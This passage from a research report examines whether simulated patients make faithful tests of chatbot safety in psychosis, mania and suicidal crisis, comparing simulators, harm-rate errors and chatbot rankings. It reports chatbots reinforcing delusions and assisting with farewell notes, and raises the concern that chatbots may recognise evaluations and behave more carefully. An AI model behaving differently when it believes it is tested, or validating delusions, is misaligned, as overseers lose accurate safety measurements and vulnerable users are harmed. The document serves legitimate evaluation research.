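| Automatic measure of drift from the topic | Not predicted | Rose |
| Correlation with clinical ratings of derailment | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Correlation with clinical ratings of tangentiality | 0.37 | 0.68 |

Both changes increased the distance between neighbouring sentences, so that distance can't be used to tell which fault is present, but the distance between words can. Words probably moved closer together under short memory because the model could draw on little except the last few words, so it produced words related to them.

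Models with a short memory match patients' speech better than models with more randomness. Nikzad and colleagues mostly found that patients' words were more alike than healthy speakers' words, and Nenchev and colleagues found that patients' answers strayed further from the question. The match is worse for sentences, which Nikzad and colleagues also mostly found to be more alike in patients. But when GPT-2 lost only the broader context, its sentences became closer in meaning to the text shortly before them, so the match may depend on how much memory the model loses.

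These are models of a disorder rather than role-play, because the disorganisation came from a known change in how GPT-2 produced words, not from a description of a patient.

The same changes would be hard to use in a harm test. A temperature high enough to disorganise the writing would probably also scramble a delusion that is supposed to stay fixed, and a simulated user with a very short memory would lose its profile and the chatbot's last reply. About 19% of GPT-2's narratives also read more like web pages than speech.

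### Prompting a model to write broken grammar

A newer experiment used prompting, the main tool of role-play, to produce disordered language. Cong, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows brain damage, in *Evaluating the utility of large language models*. They gave GPT-4o-mini a definition and real examples of agrammatic speech, in which people leave out words such as "is" and "the", and had it write 6,000 such utterances. They had discarded several earlier prompts because the output was too fluent or generic.

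Twelve speech-language pathologists and trained students then judged whether short excerpts came from a person with aphasia or from AI. They correctly identified 50% of the AI-written utterances, the rate expected from guessing. They also mistook 42% of the real utterances for AI, and their agreement with one another was −0.03, slightly worse than chance. Because the raters had trouble recognising real patients too, their failure to detect the AI is weak evidence that the imitations are good. Cong and colleagues claim only that the model captured some surface features, and note that five utterances may be too few to judge.

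Agrammatic speech should also be easier to imitate than formal thought disorder, because a writer can get close to it by following a simple rule, such as deleting function words and simplifying verbs. No similar rule produces a reply that drifts away from the question while still appearing to answer it. Success in simulating aphasia would therefore be weak evidence that models can simulate psychosis, even if the raters had agreed.

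### Typos and other surface changes

Developers often try to make simulated users less polished by telling the model to write carelessly. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) told four assistant models playing ordinary users to keep messages short, spread their requests over several turns and make occasional typos. An AI-text detector still rated the models' messages only 0% to 3% likely to be human on average, compared with 90% for real users' messages. The typos evidently did little to change the rest of the style.

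Instructions that change what a patient discloses may work better. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), a study of general medicine, told simulated patients to be less specific about where a symptom was, when it began and what made it worse. Clinicians found these patients more realistic than those in PatientSim, the simulator they were based on. PatientSim also has a "high confusion" setting that produces tangential or inconsistent replies. This is one of the few existing controls that resemble thought disorder, although it was designed for emergency medicine.

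Adding errors can even make simulated users match patients on a linguistic marker without reproducing the symptom associated with it. Misspellings raise perplexity, which He and colleagues found to be weakly associated with incoherence. A developer could add typos until simulated users had the same average perplexity as patients, yet every message might still be easy to follow.

A stricter check would correct the spelling in both sets of messages before measuring them, then look at several markers together. When GPT-2 had a short memory, its words became closer in meaning while the text drifted from its topic, a combination that random typos would not produce.

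Disorganised thinking also doesn't always show in writing. *Latent mechanisms of language disorganization relate to specific dimensions of psychopathology* notes that people can, in principle, hold back unusual associations by regulating what they say. This could be another reason why a real user's writing might become disorganised only at times, a pattern that adding errors at a constant rate would not reproduce.

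### Why simulated patients are so orderly

Simulated users may be unfaithful partly because their profiles contain too little detail. *PatientAct* (2026) notes that early simulators received little more than demographics and a complaint, so the model improvised the patient's beliefs during the conversation. Later profiles added beliefs and life events, but not what had triggered the current episode or what kept it going. Without those details, a model might portray a standard patient who explains everything clearly.

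This explanation accounts for only part of the problem. In *The Average Patient*, even long depression personas written with psychologists restored less than half of the variation among real people. Personas also helped only partly in ordinary chat. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots against different simulated users, then scored the chatbots on checklists for real tasks. Chatbots satisfied 53.6% of the items when trained with a basic role-playing simulator, 57.7% when the simulator was given personas, and 61.5% when the simulator had been trained on human messages. Using a larger role-playing model brought no significant gain.

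Safety training may also make simulated users less faithful. Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Eeyore* that developers train general-purpose models to be positive, supportive and safe, which limits how well any prompt can make them express distorted thinking or thoughts of self-harm. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Their depression simulator, Eeyore, started as an assistant model that had already had this kind of training. If Eeyore is more realistic than prompted models, the limit applies to prompting, and further training can at least partly remove it.

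Further evidence suggests that safety training is not the main cause. When models filled in depression questionnaires from short profiles, their answers indicated suicidal thoughts far too often, which is hard to explain if training suppresses the subject. Simulated users are too polite even in tasks that involve no danger. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing people who wanted help with code, used too many thanks, greetings and farewells and rarely produced the terse messages that real users write. Safety training could still soften how a simulated patient talks about suicide or hasten the patient's recovery. Testing that would require comparing two versions of a model that differed only in safety training, and no known study has done this with models playing patients.

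The best-supported explanation is the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Developers take a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and train it to follow instructions and give complete, well-organised answers. These habits are poorly suited to playing a confused or reluctant user. Naous and colleagues trained simulators from both kinds of model and found that those built from base models predicted real users' messages better. For their larger model, perplexity (lower is better) was 27.25 starting from the assistant version and below 15 starting from the base version. In a preliminary test on writing tasks, *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap* found that a small base model behaved more like real users than its assistant version did.

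Assistant training usually includes safety training, so these experiments can't separate the effects of the two. They also used ordinary conversations, but one result is relevant to how easily simulated patients are persuaded. When a chatbot said it was unsure of an answer and suggested another subject, GPT-4o playing the user kept to its original question 71% of the time, compared with 95% for UserLM-8b, a model trained on human messages. The same tendency to follow the other speaker's lead could explain why Alice, the simulated client with anxiety, went along with her therapists' suggestions.

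### Training on messages that people wrote

Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b on 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. They reversed the usual training task by giving the model the conversation so far and a short summary of the user's goal, then having it predict the user's next message. Its opening messages scored 80% on the detector on which real users scored 90%. However, models trained this way stray from their instructions or stop before conveying what they were supposed to ask.

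In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this with reinforcement learning. They rewarded their model, UserLM-2.0, for covering the user's goal, ending the conversation at the right time and being classified as real by a detector trained to separate real from simulated users. They retrained the detector every 25 steps so that the simulator could not rely on a single way of passing as real.

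| | GPT-5.6 Sol, instructed to act as a user | UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | UserLM-2.0 | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the goal conveyed | 80% | 76% | 88% | 96% |
| Conversations that fooled at least one of three detectors | 10% | 68% | 72% | 100% |
| Average "human" score from a detector specialised in that simulator | 0.3% | 25% | 9% | 96% |
| Words used per item of information | 83 | 54 | 59 | 34 |
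| Conversations valid on all criteria | 7% | 28% | 46% | 80% |

This is a large improvement on the best earlier simulator, which produced valid conversations 14% of the time. But reinforcement learning also made UserLM-2.0 easier for the specialised detector to recognise. The training improved the model's performance on its task but introduced some regular patterns into its output.

Real users revealed 56% of what they wanted in their first message, while two instructed assistant models revealed 70% to 77%. UserLM-2.0 was closer to the human pattern.

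Gul and colleagues also had a language model judge how natural the conversations were. Simulators trained on the judge's scores fooled a detector in only 14% or 25% of conversations, depending on the scoring method, compared with 42% for simulators trained with no reward for naturalness. Simulators trained against a detector that never changed did even worse, at 11%. Developers who try to improve a simulated patient by maximising a language model's realism ratings could therefore make it less realistic.

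Suh and colleagues gave 283 participants writing tasks to test whether people notice the benefit of training a simulator on human messages. Participants preferred the chatbot trained with such a simulator to the original chatbot 58% of the time. They preferred the chatbot trained with a role-playing simulator to the original only 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from no improvement.

Eeyore applies the approach to depression. Liu, Brie and colleagues selected 3,042 human conversations from depression forums, counselling transcripts and crowd-sourced support chats, then refined the model with preferences, including 250 from mental health experts. Fifteen counsellors and advanced psychology students rated Eeyore above two simulators based on GPT-4o on all five measures, although some differences were not statistically significant. The largest gains were in avoiding AI-like replies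 and expressing emotion subtly. On symptom severity, an automatic interviewer gave the three simulators almost the same scores, between 4.22 and 4.29 out of 5.

Eeyore did not test the parts of its training separately, so its results may not be due entirely to the real conversations. It also did not require the people in those conversations to have a diagnosis of depression.

No comparable model exists for psychosis, mania or suicidal crisis. General chat collections probably contain some messages from people in these states, but too few to teach a model much about them. Gul and colleagues also used only conversations labelled non-toxic, which may have excluded some messages about suicide or violence. Training on patients' chats would create a privacy problem, because, as they mention, a model can repeat private information from its training data.

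### SimAI's network of symptoms

Li and colleagues tried to improve how the simulated patient's psychology is modelled, rather than the prose. SimAI represents each user as a network of thoughts, emotions, behaviours, bodily sensations and outside events, with arrows showing which ones cause or reinforce others. In one example, missing work and hearing voices reinforce each other.

One model, the Observer, builds the network from a profile. A second, the Actor, receives the network and plays the user. Between 1% and 16% of the connections start out hidden, so the user does not recognise or report them at first, but the conversation can bring them out. After each practice conversation, the Observer reconstructs a network from what the user said. The researchers then train the Actor to prefer conversations whose reconstructed networks resemble the original.

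This gives the Actor useful feedback without requiring one correct reply. It could also reward too much insight, because a patient's network is easy to reconstruct when he explains that the voices keep him from work and that staying home makes them worse. The researchers tell the Actor not to state the network outright, but that doesn't remove the incentive.

They tested how much each part contributed on 45 profiles, with four conversations per profile. They measured diversity as the average distance in meaning between each reply and the most similar reply from another run. GPT-5 rated authenticity and realism from 1 to 5.

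| What the simulator used | Diversity | Authenticity | Behavioural realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.33 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Profile and a network built by GPT-5 | 0.33 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Profile and a network built by the Observer | 0.36 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Observer's network and the trained Actor | 0.39 | 4.3 | 4.4 |

A richer description alone improved the ratings but not diversity, which fits the other evidence that thin profiles are only part of the problem. The comparison has no human figure for diversity, so 0.39 may be closer to real patients than 0.33, or it may be too high. The ratings come from a language model, the kind of judge that misled training in the UserLM-2.0 experiments. SimAI was also more varied than Eeyore, which repeated itself heavily when its profile left much unspecified, even though it was trained on human text.

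Thirty mental health professionals and trainees then interviewed SimAI and three other simulators for 15 minutes each, using a patient profile they had written for a condition they knew how to treat. SimAI had the highest average scores for authenticity (4.60 out of 5) and resemblance to a patient (4.47). One rater praised replies as short as "Numb". But SimAI scored 3.87 for staying consistent with its role, compared with 4.47 for the best competitor, so some of the added variety may have looked like contradiction.

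In a test of AI-related psychosis, Li and colleagues used a simulator, SimAI, to create 42 users who held long, partly prefilled conversations with three chatbots. GPT-4o had the highest average risk score, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbots' failures resembled those that experts had found by playing vulnerable users. SimAI can therefore provoke recognisable failures, but this does not show that its users write like people with psychosis. Its networks come from 516 published case reports and its first practice conversations came from another simulator, so it did not learn how patients type from either source. Li and colleagues say that their safety estimates depend on the simulator's clinical validity, and call for checks against long-term human data.

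### Mixing several simulators

A cheaper approach is to use more than one imperfect simulator. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap* sorted conversations by user behaviour and compared the shares of real and simulated users in each category. It then paired simulators and chose one from the pair at random for each conversation. Two groups of real users had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.028 in coding and 0.020 in writing, where 0 means identical behaviour.

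| Pair | Task | Better simulator alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | Coding | 0.246 | 0.226 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | Writing | 0.466 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b | Writing | 0.411 | 0.401 |
| Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Coding | 0.297 | 0.346 |

Mixing simulators helps when they err in opposite directions. Suppose half of real users write tersely, while one simulator does so 20% of the time and another 80%. An equal mixture writes tersely 50% of the time, which matches real users. If the two simulators instead write tersely 10% and 20% of the time, the mixture does so 15% of the time, which is worse than the second simulator alone.

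For the same reason, mixing cannot reproduce the disorganised messages seen in psychosis if no available simulator ever writes them. Each conversation also still comes from a single simulator, so mixing can improve the spread of a group without making any individual user more believable.

### Starting from a real person's history

Real histories can supply details that a developer would not think to invent. *The Average Patient* restored much of the natural variety in depression symptoms by giving models real questionnaire answers, and Shimgekar and colleagues imitated individual Reddit users from their posts. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) builds personas from real users' long chat logs, simulates everyday conversations with a chatbot that has a memory, and introduces a mental health crisis only after those conversations have accumulated. Its scenarios include uneven recovery and ambiguously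 expressed distress.

This design supplies the chat history that ten-round tests lack. The chatbot can also detect a change in the user, because the history shows how the same person writes on an ordinary day. But the crisis is added to that history, so the model simulating the user still generates what the user writes during it.

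## Whether safety test results survive an unfaithful simulator

A fault in a simulated user matters to a harm test only if it changes the test's conclusion. Researchers might still identify the safer of two chatbots using simulated users whose messages are eight times too long, but they might pick the wrong one if too few of those users hide their distress, however realistic their writing is. The effect depends on how researchers build the users and what they claim based on the results.

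### Who the simulated users are

For SIM-VAIL, Weilnhammer and colleagues ran each of their 30 profiles three times against each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user, tried to bring out a safety failure, and ended the conversation when it judged it had found one. The median conversation lasted eight exchanges. Stopping early had little effect on the scores. When the researchers continued 766 conversations to the full ten exchanges, the average score for concerning behaviour rose by 0.23 points on the 10-point scale.

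Aquilina and colleagues built 30 personas from 40 reported cases in which chatbots had reinforced delusions. A language model played each persona for 16 turns, following a schedule that moved from casual talk to thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. Each persona had one version with a delusion about a sentient AI, a special bond with the chatbot or a spiritual mission, and another with the same distress but no delusion.

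Safety tests can also use prewritten messages instead of a live simulator. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) scripted 30 messages from a stressed, isolated and sleep-deprived man who moves from odd experiences to psychotic ideas about technology. They sent one message a day to 15 models, using the same script however each model replied. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* used only 16 opening messages, which a model rewrote from published vignettes, and didn't continue the conversations. Four chatbots answered each message, mainly to test whether language models could grade the 64 replies as people did.

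Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, ran the largest test. In August 2026 it published more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and 157 simulated users in suicidal crisis, psychosis or mania. The conversations average about 20 messages, as long as a full SIM-VAIL conversation. Transluce made the users more realistic with anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic on how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, but it still designed many of the users as difficult edge cases.

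| Test | Safest results | Least safe results |
|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for concerning behaviour | Grok 4 had the highest |
| Aquilina and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed a delusion in under 5% of turns | Three smaller open-weight models did so in 53% to 61% |
| Sterna and colleagues | Claude Haiku, Opus and Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of illness by day 6 | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never did |
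| Transluce | The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model | GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82% |

These tests also define harm differently. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, a reply fails one criterion if it challenges or questions the delusion, because the user might respond by looking for more evidence. In one of SIM-VAIL's psychosis profiles, the better response is to gently steer the user towards re-evaluating reality. A chatbot that gently questions a delusion could therefore pass one test and lose marks on the other, and making the simulated user more realistic would not resolve which test is right.

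### Mental health in developers' own reports

Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the August version of GPT-5 a mental health score of 0.273 and the October version 0.926. It warns that the error rates do not represent average use, because OpenAI chose the test's more than 1,000 conversations for being challenging. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on difficult requests from real use and from people who deliberately tried to cause failures. These tests cover harmful requests in general, not only mental health.

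Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* reports multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, in which Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%. Anthropic also has its models continue real conversations that users shared through a feedback button, a method close to replay. Psychosis and mania are less prominent in Anthropic's evaluations. One of its system cards divides mental health evaluations into two categories, "suicide and self-harm" and "disordered eating".

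A chatbot's hidden instructions can matter as much as the model. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that some responses about suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models, and that changing the instructions on its consumer site largely fixed this. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested models through developer interfaces, without such instructions. This may not have biased their scores much, because Transluce found that consumer apps were not generally safer than developer interfaces, apart from showing banners with crisis resources.

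### Two ways to get a harm rate wrong

Suppose researchers sort users by presentation, meaning the way their condition shows in the conversation. For each presentation, let p be its share among real users and q its share among simulated ones. Let h be the rate at which a chatbot responds harmfully to real users with that presentation, and ĥ the rate for simulated users. The error in the overall harm rate is then

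simulated − real = Σqĥ − Σph

Adding and subtracting Σqh splits this into two parts:

simulated − real = Σ(q − p)h + Σq(ĥ − h)

The sum Σ(q − p)h is the error from having the wrong mix of users, and Σq(ĥ − h) is the error from portraying users in a way that changes the chatbot's behaviour. Correcting either error would not remove the other.

Earlier evidence points to faults in both the mix of simulated patients and their portrayal. When models answered depression questionnaires from a short profile, nearly all the severely depressed patients they simulated had suicidal thoughts, which is a fault in the mix. A simulated client who agrees to every suggestion is a fault in the portrayal if the chatbot would have behaved worse with a client who argued.

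The two errors can also cancel. If a simulator leaves out the users a chatbot handles worst but makes the others press the chatbot harder than real users would, the measured harm rate could still match the real one. A correct harm rate is therefore weak evidence that the simulated users are faithful.

### How the wrong mix reverses a ranking

In this invented example, users in suicidal crisis either state their intent explicitly or only hint at it. The simulator portrays both kinds of user perfectly, but 90% of simulated users are explicit, compared with 30% of real users.

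| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with explicit users | 10% | 25% |
| Failure rate with indirect users | 50% | 30% |
| Overall rate with real users | 38% | 28.5% |
| Overall rate with simulated users | 14% | 25.5% |

With real users, A fails in (0.3 × 10%) + (0.7 × 50%) = 38% of conversations, so B is safer. The simulated users make A look safer because their incorrect mix lowers A's failure rate by 24 percentage points but B's by only 3. B does almost equally well with both kinds of user. The two chatbots tie when 4/7 of users, or about 57%, are explicit, so A will wrongly appear safer in any test with a larger share of explicit users.

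If one chatbot had a lower failure rate for both kinds of user, its average would be lower whatever the mix, and the order could not reverse in this way. So before worrying about the exact proportions, researchers can check whether one chatbot does better on every presentation they tested.

Even with the right mix of users, the test could mislead if the simulated hints were too obvious. Suppose A failed with only 20% of simulated indirect users and B with 27%. With the correct 30:70 mix, their overall failure rates would be 17% and 26.4%, and A would again look safer. This worry is realistic because when clinicians read VERA-MH's conversations, their ratings of how openly users disclosed risk matched the simulator's instructions little better than chance.

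Current chatbots seem to have more trouble with users who express distress indirectly. Transluce found that newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis but would still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that it was about the user's own. A few also helped with farewell notes. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said that models "aren't great at detecting" distress behind such requests. A test mostly of explicit crises would miss much of the remaining problem.

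### Evidence that a failure can happen

The claim that a chatbot can fail in a particular way requires the least fidelity from a simulated user. If the simulated user writes something that a person might plausibly send, and the chatbot endorses a plan to confront an imagined persecutor, the failure has happened, even if such messages are rare. Doctors found most of SIM-VAIL's messages plausible, which is enough to support this claim.

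Finding no failures is much weaker evidence. SIM-VAIL has 18 conversations per chatbot for psychosis. Even with a perfect simulator and independent conversations, a chatbot that failed 15% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting through all 18 without a failure (0.85¹⁸ = 0.054). The conversations also come from only six profiles, so they provide little evidence about users whom no profile describes.

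### Is SIM-VAIL a floor on the risk?

Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users don't capture the full variety of real patients, and conclude that the results show "a clinically meaningful risk floor". A floor should be a value that the true risk can't fall below. The results set a floor for the range of failures, since these chatbots can fail in at least the ways the test found, but not necessarily for how often they fail.

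Leaving out some kinds of users could bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose the simulated profiles elicit harmful replies in 40% of conversations, but half of real users are unlike any of the profiles and elicit them in only 5%. The true rate would be 22.5%, so the 40% estimate would not be the lower bound it was supposed to be. If the missing users were harder to handle than the simulated ones, the true rate would be above 40%.

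One of the team's own experiments shows why the estimate could be too high. In each of several hundred conversations, they took the user message just before the first seriously concerning reply. They had the chatbot answer that message again, along with a rewritten version that put less pressure on it but kept the same user, context and tone. The replies to the rewritten messages were far less concerning. Because the chatbot answered both versions afresh, an unusually bad original reply can't explain the difference.

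The size of that effect applies only to moments when a chatbot had already gone wrong. Still, it shows that pressure from the user matters, and SIM-VAIL's simulated users apply pressure deliberately. The rise in concerning behaviour over each conversation, which was steepest for psychosis and mania, may partly reflect a simulated user who keeps pushing until the chatbot gives in.

Other features of the test could make the estimate too low. SIM-VAIL's conversations stop at ten exchanges, while real ones can run to hundreds of messages. Its simulated users may not ask for step-by-step methods of self-harm or violence, although real users sometimes might. Nobody knows whether these omissions outweigh the deliberate pressure. SIM-VAIL uses the lower bound as an estimate of frequency when it argues that even a modest risk per conversation matters because millions of people use chatbots. That argument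 depends on simulating the right mix of users and portraying them accurately, and SIM-VAIL has not shown that it does either.

Transluce's rates of 2% to 36% are limited in the same way, because they describe 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult, rather than the people who use these chatbots. Data on real use can make the mix of simulated users more representative, but the accuracy of the harm rate still depends on how closely chatbots' reactions to simulated users match their reactions to real ones.

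### What happened when people replaced the simulator

Nobody has run a psychiatric harm test with both real and simulated patients. The closest evidence about outcomes comes from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares 451 people with 31 simulators on the same airline and shop tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the customer service agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%, and lower with all four models specially trained to imitate users or people. The researchers attribute the lower rates to those models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

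The general-purpose simulators made the job easier by volunteering information, staying polite and rarely complaining. But a simulator's style turned out to be a poor guide to how well the agent would do. The researchers scored how closely each simulator's communication style matched people's, from 0 to 100. They also grouped the tasks by difficulty and calculated the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human users. These are some of their results, with one group of people compared against others as a benchmark:

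| Who played the customer | Match in communication style | Average gap in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 8.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 9.6 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.8 | 11.7 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 17.2 points |

GPT-4o's messages were quite unlike a customer's. Only 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Yet the agent's success rate with GPT-4o was almost as close to its rate with people as its rates with two groups of people were to each other. GPT-5.1 wrote more like a person, but the agent's success rate with it was much further from the human figure. The difference between GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B could be due to chance.

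Making a simulator more human in some respects can make the test worse. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on what they had learned about real customers, some features of its messages moved closer to people's, but the average gap in success rate grew from 18 to 29 points on the 50 tasks they tried. A developer who shortens a simulated patient's messages and adds hesitations therefore cannot assume that the harm rate has become more accurate.

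For psychiatric tests, these results are only a warning. The people were paid participants playing customers, and the researchers caution that the gaps may differ in clinical settings. The direction of the error could also differ, because an agreeable customer makes an agent look more competent, but SIM-VAIL's instructions to provoke failures could easily outweigh any agreeableness. The main comparison also used only one agent, so it can't show whether several agents would rank the same with simulated users as with people.

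### Comparing chatbots

A ranking of chatbots by harm rate can be correct even when the estimated rates are wrong. If a simulator adds 20 percentage points to every chatbot's rate, the order stays the same. The order can change if the simulator's errors affect some chatbots more than others.

Weilnhammer and colleagues retested their safest chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the same model had simulated the users and another Claude model, Opus 4.5, had scored the conversations as a whole. With GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge, Sonnet 4.5's average score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.02 to 1.9, where 1 is the lowest possible. The next safest chatbot, GPT-5, had scored 3.02 in the original test.

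The paper concludes that Claude's good result was not due to using simulators and judges from the same family. Claude's new score makes it unlikely that this explains the whole lead, but GPT-5's score of 3.02 came from the old simulator and judge, and could have been higher or lower with the new pair. Because both roles changed at once, the test also can't show how much of the increase in Claude's score came from different user messages and how much from stricter marking. A better check would run all nine chatbots with several simulators and the same judge.

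SIM-VAIL also suggests that the mix of simulated users matters, because the differences in risk between chatbots depended on the user's condition (a statistical interaction). Grok 3 and Grok 4 were far riskier than the other chatbots with simulated manic users, but about as risky as the others with simulated users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. A test made up mainly of users with obsessive-compulsive disorder would barely distinguish Grok from safer chatbots.

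The differences between chatbots varied by condition, but the overall differences explain about five and a half times as much variation as this interaction. In a balanced experiment like this one, an effect's F statistic multiplied by its degrees of freedom is proportional to the variation it explains. That product is 102.4 × 8 = 819 for the overall differences and 4.65 × 32 = 149 for the interaction. The size of this gap suggests that a moderate change in the mix of conditions would leave the chatbots in broadly the same order.

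A different mix of profiles could still change the order in the middle of the ranking, where GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the two Gemini models varied more across profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe across the profiles, and the two Grok models and Llama 3.1 were concerning across most of them, so their relative positions should change little. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that a leaderboard can mislead unless it specifies which users a chatbot fails. This calculation covers only the mix of profiles in the test, so it can't reveal an error that affects every simulated user, such as writing too clearly.

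Agreement between tests with different kinds of user is more persuasive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well with both SIM-VAIL's pushy simulated users and Sterna and colleagues' fixed script. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly with that script and with the real users' conversations that DelusionEval replayed. Grok did poorly in both SIM-VAIL and DelusionEval. Slashdot's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User To Test Chatbot Safety* describes another test in which Grok and Gemini did worst and the newest GPT and Claude models did best. These tests probably share some faults, but the replayed messages came from people, so a fault in simulated writing can't explain every result.

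Rankings are less trustworthy when models' scores are close. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations on subjects from learning to emotional support. The rankings changed with the benchmark, the age of the simulated users and the weight given to each measure. If such choices can reorder models even when the simulator stays the same, a lead of a point or two on a psychiatric test isn't enough reason for a hospital or a parent to choose one chatbot over another.

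### Do chatbots know they are being tested?

A chatbot that recognises a simulated user might behave more carefully than it would with a person. In the error formula, ĥ would then be lower than h, and the test would understate the risk. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case of a chatbot recognising that it was being audited. This is somewhat reassuring, but a chatbot can recognise an audit without mentioning it.

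In ordinary conversations, AI-text detectors easily distinguish instructed simulators' messages from real users' messages, so there are cues that a target chatbot could pick up. That doesn't mean it notices them or acts on them. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and should be read alongside evidence that the model is aware of being evaluated. That warning concerns alignment tests in general, not conversations with simulated patients.

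A model's ability to recognize a test could also distort comparisons between old and new models. If newer models are better at detecting tests, some of their apparent improvement might disappear with real users. Researchers could check for this by giving a chatbot a real conversation and a simulated one with the same clinical content, then comparing its replies. No known study has done this for psychosis, mania or suicidal crisis.

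### What causes a harmful reply

Comparing two versions of the same simulated user can cancel out some of the simulator's faults. Aquilina and colleagues did this to measure the effect of a delusion on chatbots' replies to someone in distress. Let D stand for users with the delusion and N for those without it. The error in the measured effect is

(ĥ_D − h_D) − (ĥ_N − h_N)

If simulated users' excessive politeness lowers the rate of harmful replies by ten points in both the version with a delusion and the version without one, the difference between the two rates is still correct. A fault that appears only when the user is deluded, such as giving up the delusion too easily, distorts that difference.

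The effect was large for some models. In conversations where a distressed user reached thoughts of self-harm or violence, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, directed the user to help at least once in 66% of cases without delusions and 22% with them. For Qwen3-30B the figures were 37% and 11%. When the researchers asked these models to rate the distress before replying, they still recognised it almost as often with a delusion as without.

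Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and the larger Llama 3.3 did the opposite, offering help more often when the user was deluded. The same feature of a message can thus make one chatbot less safe and another more cautious, so a simulator that gets it wrong could change how the chatbots rank, as in the invented example.

Weilnhammer and colleagues made a simpler comparison by also simulating mentally healthy users with the same six aims as the vulnerable ones. The chatbots' behavior was less concerning with the healthy users. This suggests that signs of illness in the conversation affect the replies, although the healthy and ill users also had different things to say.

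The most useful experiment for this report's question would change only how a message is written. Researchers could write the same delusional claim in tidy paragraphs, short fragments and disorganised sentences, then compare the chatbots' replies. No known study has done this for psychosis. The rewritten messages in SIM-VAIL come closest, but they changed what the user was asking for as well as the wording. Aquilina and colleagues varied how quickly the user's distress grew and found almost no effect on average. That result is about timing, so it doesn't show that chatbots ignore spelling, length or incoherence.

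Until someone runs that experiment, a difference between simulated and real writing can't be converted into a difference in harm.

### What happens to the person

A simulated conversation cannot show that a chatbot made someone's psychosis worse, because no patient takes part. Aquilina and colleagues therefore describe their scores as measures of the chatbots' responses, not of clinical outcomes. To predict outcomes, a simulator would have to react as a patient would, and researchers would need evidence from patients linking those reactions to later health.

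In a second experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's replies over the next five exchanges were less concerning by an average of 0.41 points. This shows that one bad reply can lead to others in a simulation. But the simulated user wrote the messages in between, so the result depends partly on how that user reacted to being calmed down. The same doubt arises in Shimgekar and colleagues' study, where the simulated Reddit users' delusional language faded as soon as the chatbot became cautious.

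The user in the fixed script can't react unrealistically to the chatbot because it doesn't react at all. It gets worse on schedule, even if the chatbot gives excellent advice on the first day. Sterna and colleagues can therefore compare how soon models detected that something was wrong, though with only one conversation per model. They can't show whether a model's speed made a user better or worse.

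Some of the differences between the models would matter a great deal to a real user. Claude Haiku 4.5 began telling the man to step away from the chatbot on day 3, and did so on 28 of the 30 days. The two GPT-5.1 models eventually recognised that he was ill but kept offering comfort and never suggested that he stop. A real person told to log off on day 3 might call a doctor, feel rejected, or move to a more agreeable chatbot, but the scripted user sends the fourth message whatever the reply.
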